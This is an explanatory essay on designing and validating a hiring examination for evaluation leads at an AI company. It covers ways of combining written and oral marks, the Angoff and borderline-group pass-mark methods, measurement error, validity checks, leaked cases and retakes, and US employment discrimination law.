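For this job, the company should use separate written and oral marks. Adding them together makes P look almost as good as Q, even though P's oral marks show that P seldom asks who else a change affects. Knowing more about firewalls will not lead P to warn the second team. The American anaesthetists who passed only their written examination faced about the same risk of licence action as those who passed neither examination.

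Rejecting R, the best judge of the three, over a few questions on statistics would be a waste, and R can probably learn the missing material in a month. The company can let R keep the oral result and retake the written paper. *Introduction and Administration of the Clinical Skill Test* describes a similar rule in South Korea's medical licensing examination in 2009, which let a candidate who passed only the practical or only the written part carry that pass over to the next year.

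Each separate pass mark adds another chance for a competent candidate to fail through bad luck. A candidate with an 84% chance of passing any one hurdle has about a 71% chance of passing two and only a 25% chance of passing eight. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that summed scores tend to be more reliable than separate ones. Requiring a pass on every oral case would therefore be a mistake.

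Many medical schools and regulators compromise by setting a pass mark for the total and a minimum number of cases passed. The University of Aberdeen requires two-thirds of them, according to University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021). With a minimum of five out of eight, the candidate above would meet the requirement about 97 times in 100. The minimum still stops someone who does brilliantly on three cases and misses the point of the other five. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, find little discussion of the practice in the literature, although many institutions use it. (An OSCE is a practical examination in which candidates move between short, separately marked stations.)

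The choice may matter less often than the argument suggests. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, nine of 13 trainee surgeons passed on the total score alone, and the same number passed when they also had to pass half of the eight stations. Candidates like P may be rare, although the station requirement exists for them, and 13 people are too few to show how often the two rules would disagree.

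For the exercise, the company can copy a rule from a Nigerian course on fitting contraceptive devices. Trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80 per cent of the others, according to *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*.

### Two ways to set the pass mark

The Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, sets a pass mark from judges' estimates. For each question, judges imagine 100 candidates who are only just competent. They estimate how many would answer correctly, and the organisers average the estimates and add up the averages, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains. For the firewall question, six judges might say 70, 75, 80, 80, 85 and 90, which average 80, so the question adds 0.80 to the pass mark. If all 40 questions together add 30, the pass mark is 30 out of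 40, or 75 per cent.

For an oral case, the judges estimate how many of the 14 marks a barely competent lead would earn. They can make these estimates before anyone takes the examination.

The borderline-group method sets the pass mark from the results of real candidates. Each examiner marks the parts of the answer and also gives an overall verdict of "not ready", "borderline" or "ready". The pass mark for a case is the average mark of the candidates whom examiners judged borderline on it. If nine candidates were borderline on the alert case and scored 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, the pass mark is 8.0.

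| Case | Angoff (of 14) | Borderline group (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Restart | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Old tasks | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Storage | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Summary | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Filter | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Late change | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Odd result | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Total (of 112) | 65.0 (58%) | 60.5 (54%) |

The storage case accounts for 1.8 of the 4.5 marks between the two totals. The judges evidently thought the case easier than it was, or the examiners' fact sheet lacks something candidates need. Someone should reread the fact sheet before the company uses either total.

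Angoff judges may picture quite different "borderline" people, and inexperienced judges tend to give middling estimates, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*. The company can reduce these problems by giving the judges a written description of a barely competent lead and showing them marks from a trial. The borderline-group method needs enough borderline candidates. With only two or three, one person's unusually good score moves the pass mark.

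A variant called borderline regression fits a line to all the candidates' marks and verdicts, and sets the pass mark where the line meets "borderline". It uses more of the information, but sources disagree about how many people it needs. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* reports that it relies on large numbers and that smaller South African examinations use a form of Angoff instead. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* (Dwyer, Wright and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a method for small groups. With a dozen candidates a year, the company should begin with Angoff and check it against borderline verdicts once it has collected them for a few years.

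Dwyer and colleagues compared the methods on a six-station examination that 45 surgeons, most of them trainees, had taken in Toronto. For senior trainees, Angoff judges set the pass mark at 57 per cent and the borderline methods gave 53, a difference that could be due to chance. For juniors, the judges chose 36 per cent, while the borderline methods still gave 53. One of 21 juniors failed at 36 per cent and six failed at 53. The judges had pictured a less experienced person when they set the junior mark, so the two methods were applying different standards.

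The researchers called a failure rate of nearly 30 per cent unacceptable and treated this as a reason to prefer the Angoff method. That may be fair to trainees who will take the course again, but a company short of evaluation leads could use the same argument to justify lowering any pass mark. The company should finalise its description of a barely competent lead before it knows how many people would fail.

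### How much luck a mark contains

The standard error of measurement shows how far a candidate's marks would vary over equivalent versions of the same examination:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If oral marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error is 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. Someone whose marks would average 58 over many versions of the examination (her true score) would get between 53.5 and 62.5 about two times in three. The 4-point gap between the two pass marks is smaller than the standard error in one person's mark.

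Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking an examination twice, with a reliability of 0.9 and a pass mark 10 points above the average. On the first attempt 1,565 passed, but only 1,107 of them passed again, and 471 who had failed the first time passed the second. In total, 929 candidates got different results on the two attempts, nearly as many as passed both.

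When the researchers included only candidates who had passed the first time, the reliability of the same examination fell to 0.70, because they were more alike. The standard error hardly changed (3.07 and 3.18). Similarly, in British physicians' examinations, the second written paper, which only people who have passed the first may take, had a lower average reliability (0.80 against 0.91) but a slightly smaller standard error. Since candidates for the model's oral examination have all passed a knowledge test, the company should report the standard error as well as the reliability.

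The model also has to account for the fact that seven marks on each of eight cases are not 56 independent pieces of evidence. *Pulse*, a magazine for family doctors, reported on a letter in which academics claim that the Royal College of General Practitioners made a similar mistake. Its final examination has 12 consultations with three scores each, and the letter claims that the college treated these as 36 independent scores. This would have made the examination look more reliable than it was, shrunk the standard error and lowered the pass mark by two or three marks.

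Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) adds one standard error to the pass mark of the practical test for doctors trained abroad, according to its *Understanding your results*. The GMC gives patients' safety as the reason, and a review of the test on its site supports the practice because unsafe doctors may otherwise pass through luck on repeated attempts or familiarity with the material. Doing the same for the oral cases would raise the pass mark to 62.5, so someone who scores 60 would fail. A candidate with a true score of 58 would then pass only about one time in six, but one with a true score of 62.5, who is clearly good enough, would fail half the time.

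A company with forty applicants can use a better method. It can pass everyone above 62.5, reject everyone below 53.5, and give those in between four more cases with new examiners. If the average mark is 65, about 28 in 100 applicants will need the extra cases, which take a little over an hour of staff time per person. The company then decides on the average of all twelve cases, which lowers the standard error to about 3.7 points. If doubt remains and the person is otherwise impressive, it can hire her and let somebody else approve network changes for the first six months.

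### The checks, in order

Cook and Hatala advise test designers to treat validity as a hypothesis, writing down each assumption that links a candidate's answers to the hiring decision and testing the most doubtful ones first. Here the assumptions are that examiners mark accurately, that eight cases represent the rest, that people who do well in the examination do well at work, and that the pass mark separates people whom the company should treat differently. The third is the weakest and testing it takes years, so the company should first run quicker checks that could show that the examination doesn't work.

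The first check is a trial on experienced and new staff, who should score differently. Researchers like this check because it is easy. In Cook and Hatala's review of 417 studies of simulation-based tests, 306 used it, and 138 of those offered no other evidence of how the scores relate to anything else or whether they are consistent with one another. A difference in scores proves little, because a test meant to measure stitching might really measure hygiene, and senior doctors would still beat students on it. In the trainee surgeons' examination, all seven seniors passed but only two of the six juniors did. This is the result one would hope for, but it doesn't show which ability separated the two groups.

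Finding no difference between the groups is a much worse result, provided the trial was big enough to detect one. With twelve people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 standard deviations, or 12 points on the orals. The same chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires about 64 people in each group. A small company that finds no difference should therefore look at the answers as well as the average scores. Its veterans may do no better because their experience has taught them to expect that nothing will go wrong.

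Next, the company has to show that a candidate can fail each case, because the nuclear regulator's auditors found critical tasks that nobody could fail. Nobody failed the gallbladder operation in the surgeons' examination either, but there were only 13 trainees, and they could all have been good at it. Colleagues can test each case by playing three candidates: one who politely approves everything, one who politely refuses everything, and one who finds the hidden fact. If either of the first two passes, the marking guide needs work. The company can also use the 24 recordings of these performances to train examiners.

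A second panel then re-scores recordings of real candidates without seeing the first panel's marks. Suppose each panel passes 20 of 30 people and they agree on 26. Two panels that each passed 20 at random would agree on about 17. On a scale where chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the panels' agreement is 0.70. The organisers should pay most attention to the four candidates on whom the panels disagreed. If all four scored near the pass mark, the cause is probably ordinary measurement error. If they didn't, the panels may be looking for different things.

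The next step is to correlate the oral scores with the knowledge test scores, which shows whether the orals could have enough incremental validity to justify their cost. Everyone in the trial should take both parts, including those who fail the knowledge test, or the range of scores will be too narrow. With 40 people and an observed correlation of 0.35, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.60. This range is wide, but it rules out the worst result, a correlation near 0.80, which would mean that the orals largely duplicated the knowledge test at extra cost.

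### Why follow-up takes so long

The last check compares scores with later performance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly

*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

| True correlation | People needed | Years at five hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 123 | 25 |
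| 0.15 | about 350 | 70 |

A validity coefficient of 0.25 would be respectable for such an examination, but confirming it would require an AI company to keep one job unchanged for 25 years, which none will do. Confirmation is even harder because the company hires only people who scored well. If it hires the top 30 per cent, a correlation of 0.25 among applicants shrinks to about 0.13 among those hired, and detecting that would require about 450 hires.

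Serious accidents are too rare for one employer to use in checking whether examination scores predict performance. Suppose there is one for every 200 years of work, and the lower-scoring half of the leads have twice as many as the upper half. A study would need about 70 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, which would take 14,000 years of work, or 28 years with 500 leads. The anaesthetists' study could detect a difference only because it covered nearly 50,000 doctors over four decades and counted licence actions, which are far more common than disasters.

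### Outcomes that come sooner

Near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't, happen more often than accidents, but counting them is misleading. A lead who reports six a year may be better than one who reports none, because the second may have had six and overlooked them. The company can instead take near misses from automatic logs, regardless of who reported them, and rate how the lead handled each one. The rating should cover whether she told the people who relied on the failed safeguard and whether she found out if it had failed before. This method still misses events that left no trace in the logs.

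Blind review of past decisions is more promising, because every lead makes decisions. After a year, the company draws ten of each lead's approvals and refusals at random and removes the lead's name, the examination score and everything that happened afterwards. Two reviewers then rate each decision on the information available at the time. Removing the outcome matters a great deal, because the anaesthetists in the 1991 study were much harsher when they knew that the harm was permanent. At 20 minutes a decision, the review takes almost seven hours of reviewers' time per lead.

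If one reviewed decision has a reliability of 0.20, ten together have a reliability of 0.71, while a supervisor's rating might have a reliability of 0.50. Suppose the examination has a reliability of 0.80 and would correlate at 0.40 with real performance if both were measured perfectly. The company would then need about 84 people to detect the relationship using blind review of ten decisions per person, or about 120 using supervisors' ratings.

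The main problem is that reviewers see only the file, so a lead who phoned the second team but wrote nothing down looks careless, while fluent memos make a lead look thorough. Reviewers who use the same marking guide as the examiners may also reward the same habits, which would raise the correlation without providing evidence about harm. A short phone call to one person affected by each decision would help with both problems, if that person still remembers the decision.

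Later examination results are an easier criterion to collect. MDDUS's *Raise pass marks for overseas graduates* describes research for the GMC on its test for doctors trained abroad, which an average of 1,281 people a year passed between 2008 and 2012. They did significantly worse than British graduates in later specialist examinations, and the researchers concluded that the test's standard was too low. Comparing later results is a sensible way to check an examination's pass mark when candidates will later take a harder one, although one examination predicts another partly because some people are good at examinations.

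Five companies with 25 leads each could reach the 123 people in about five years. They would have to use the same cases and review decisions in the same way. They should also compare people only within each company, because if one company has both stronger candidates and more lenient reviewers, mixing the marks will produce a correlation even if scores predict nothing within any company. A university could hold the data so no company would have to show its near misses to a competitor. Of these substitutes, blind review pooled across companies seems the most likely to give an answer within a decade, though nobody has shown that its ratings track real harm.

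### Leaked cases and second attempts

With only eight cases, the examination will leak within a few months because candidates talk to each other, some without any wish to cheat. The company should write about three times as many cases as it needs, and create a second version of several of them with the same opening message but different hidden facts. A candidate who has heard that "the answer is the second team" will then confidently give the wrong answer in the version without a second team.

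Leaks also show up in the marks. Suppose the average on the alert case rises from 8.1 to 10.3 between one group of 20 candidates and the next, while the averages on the other seven cases stay level. If marks on the case have a standard deviation of 2.5, a rise that large would rarely happen by chance, and the company should retire the case. To have replacements ready, it can include one new case that doesn't count toward the result. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an examination at Michigan State University in which two of the eight stations were trials of new cases.

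Each retake gives a candidate another chance to pass by luck. Someone with a true score of 54 passes a 58-point line about 19 times in 100. Given three attempts, the same person passes at least once 46 times in 100, even without learning anything in between. But a first failure can also be bad luck, and under the American federal guidelines on employment tests, employers should give applicants a reasonable opportunity to retake them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). One retake after six months, on new cases, seems a fair limit. The company should publish the rule in advance and make no exceptions, because unequal treatment of candidates retaking a test contributed to the dispute at Vogtle.

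### Employment law and differences between groups

An employer may have to defend its examination in court if one group passes less often than another. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) summarises the leading American case, Griggs v. Duke Power. Duke Power required a school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its best-paid departments, and white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that such requirements are unlawful unless business necessity justifies them, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

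In 1991, Congress wrote rules for challenging a test that puts one group at a disadvantage into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The claimant must first show the disadvantage. The employer must then show that the test is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the claimant can win by naming an equally effective alternative that has less effect on the group and that the employer refused to adopt. British law on indirect discrimination similarly requires the test to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

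The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 describe how an employer can show that a test is job-related, but they are hard to apply to this examination. Employers often argue that a test's tasks match those of the job. According to the text in Corada's *Technical standards for content validity studies*, that argument does not suit a test said to measure a trait such as intelligence, common sense or "judgment". For such a test the employer needs evidence such as a correlation between scores and job performance, which a small company can't get for decades. The guidelines also rule out using the examination's name or reputation as evidence (Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1607.9* (2016)).

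The company can best defend the examination by claiming only that it samples the lead's work. Candidates decide on requests and find out who relies on a safeguard, and the company can use the job analysis to show that leads do the same. This claim is honest only if the cases closely resemble the job, and it doesn't justify telling the board that the examination measures judgement in general.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, may soon withdraw these guidelines. In September 2025 it decided to stop investigating complaints based only on unequal effects, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, projected to take effect in January 2027. National Law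 Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that Title VII would stay the same, that rejected applicants could still sue, and that states such as New Jersey and Illinois are strengthening their own rules. Employers would still have to prove that a test is job-related, but without official instructions for doing so.

Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a pass rate below 80 per cent of the best-performing group's rate generally counts as evidence of a disadvantage. If 36 of 60 men pass (60 per cent) and 18 of 40 women pass (45 per cent), the ratio is 0.75. With so few people, a gap this large could easily be due to chance, and there could as easily be a real difference even if the ratio were 0.85. The company should therefore combine the figures from several years.

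The choice of pass mark can by itself widen the gap in pass rates between groups. Suppose one group averages 65 on the orals and another 61, both with a standard deviation of 10. At a pass mark of 58, 76 per cent of the first group pass and 62 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.82. Adding one standard error as a safety margin raises the pass mark to 62.5, and the ratio drops to 0.74. A company that raises the pass mark needs a reason it could give to a rejected candidate, and giving extra cases to everyone near the pass mark is easier to defend than failing most of them.

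If one group scores lower than another, the company can look for the part of the examination that produces the gap. If the gap appears on the orals but mostly disappears when someone marks the transcripts, the examiners were probably responding to candidates' voices, and the company should correct everyone's marks before it makes any offers. It can't set different pass marks for different groups, because American law forbids employers to do so on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
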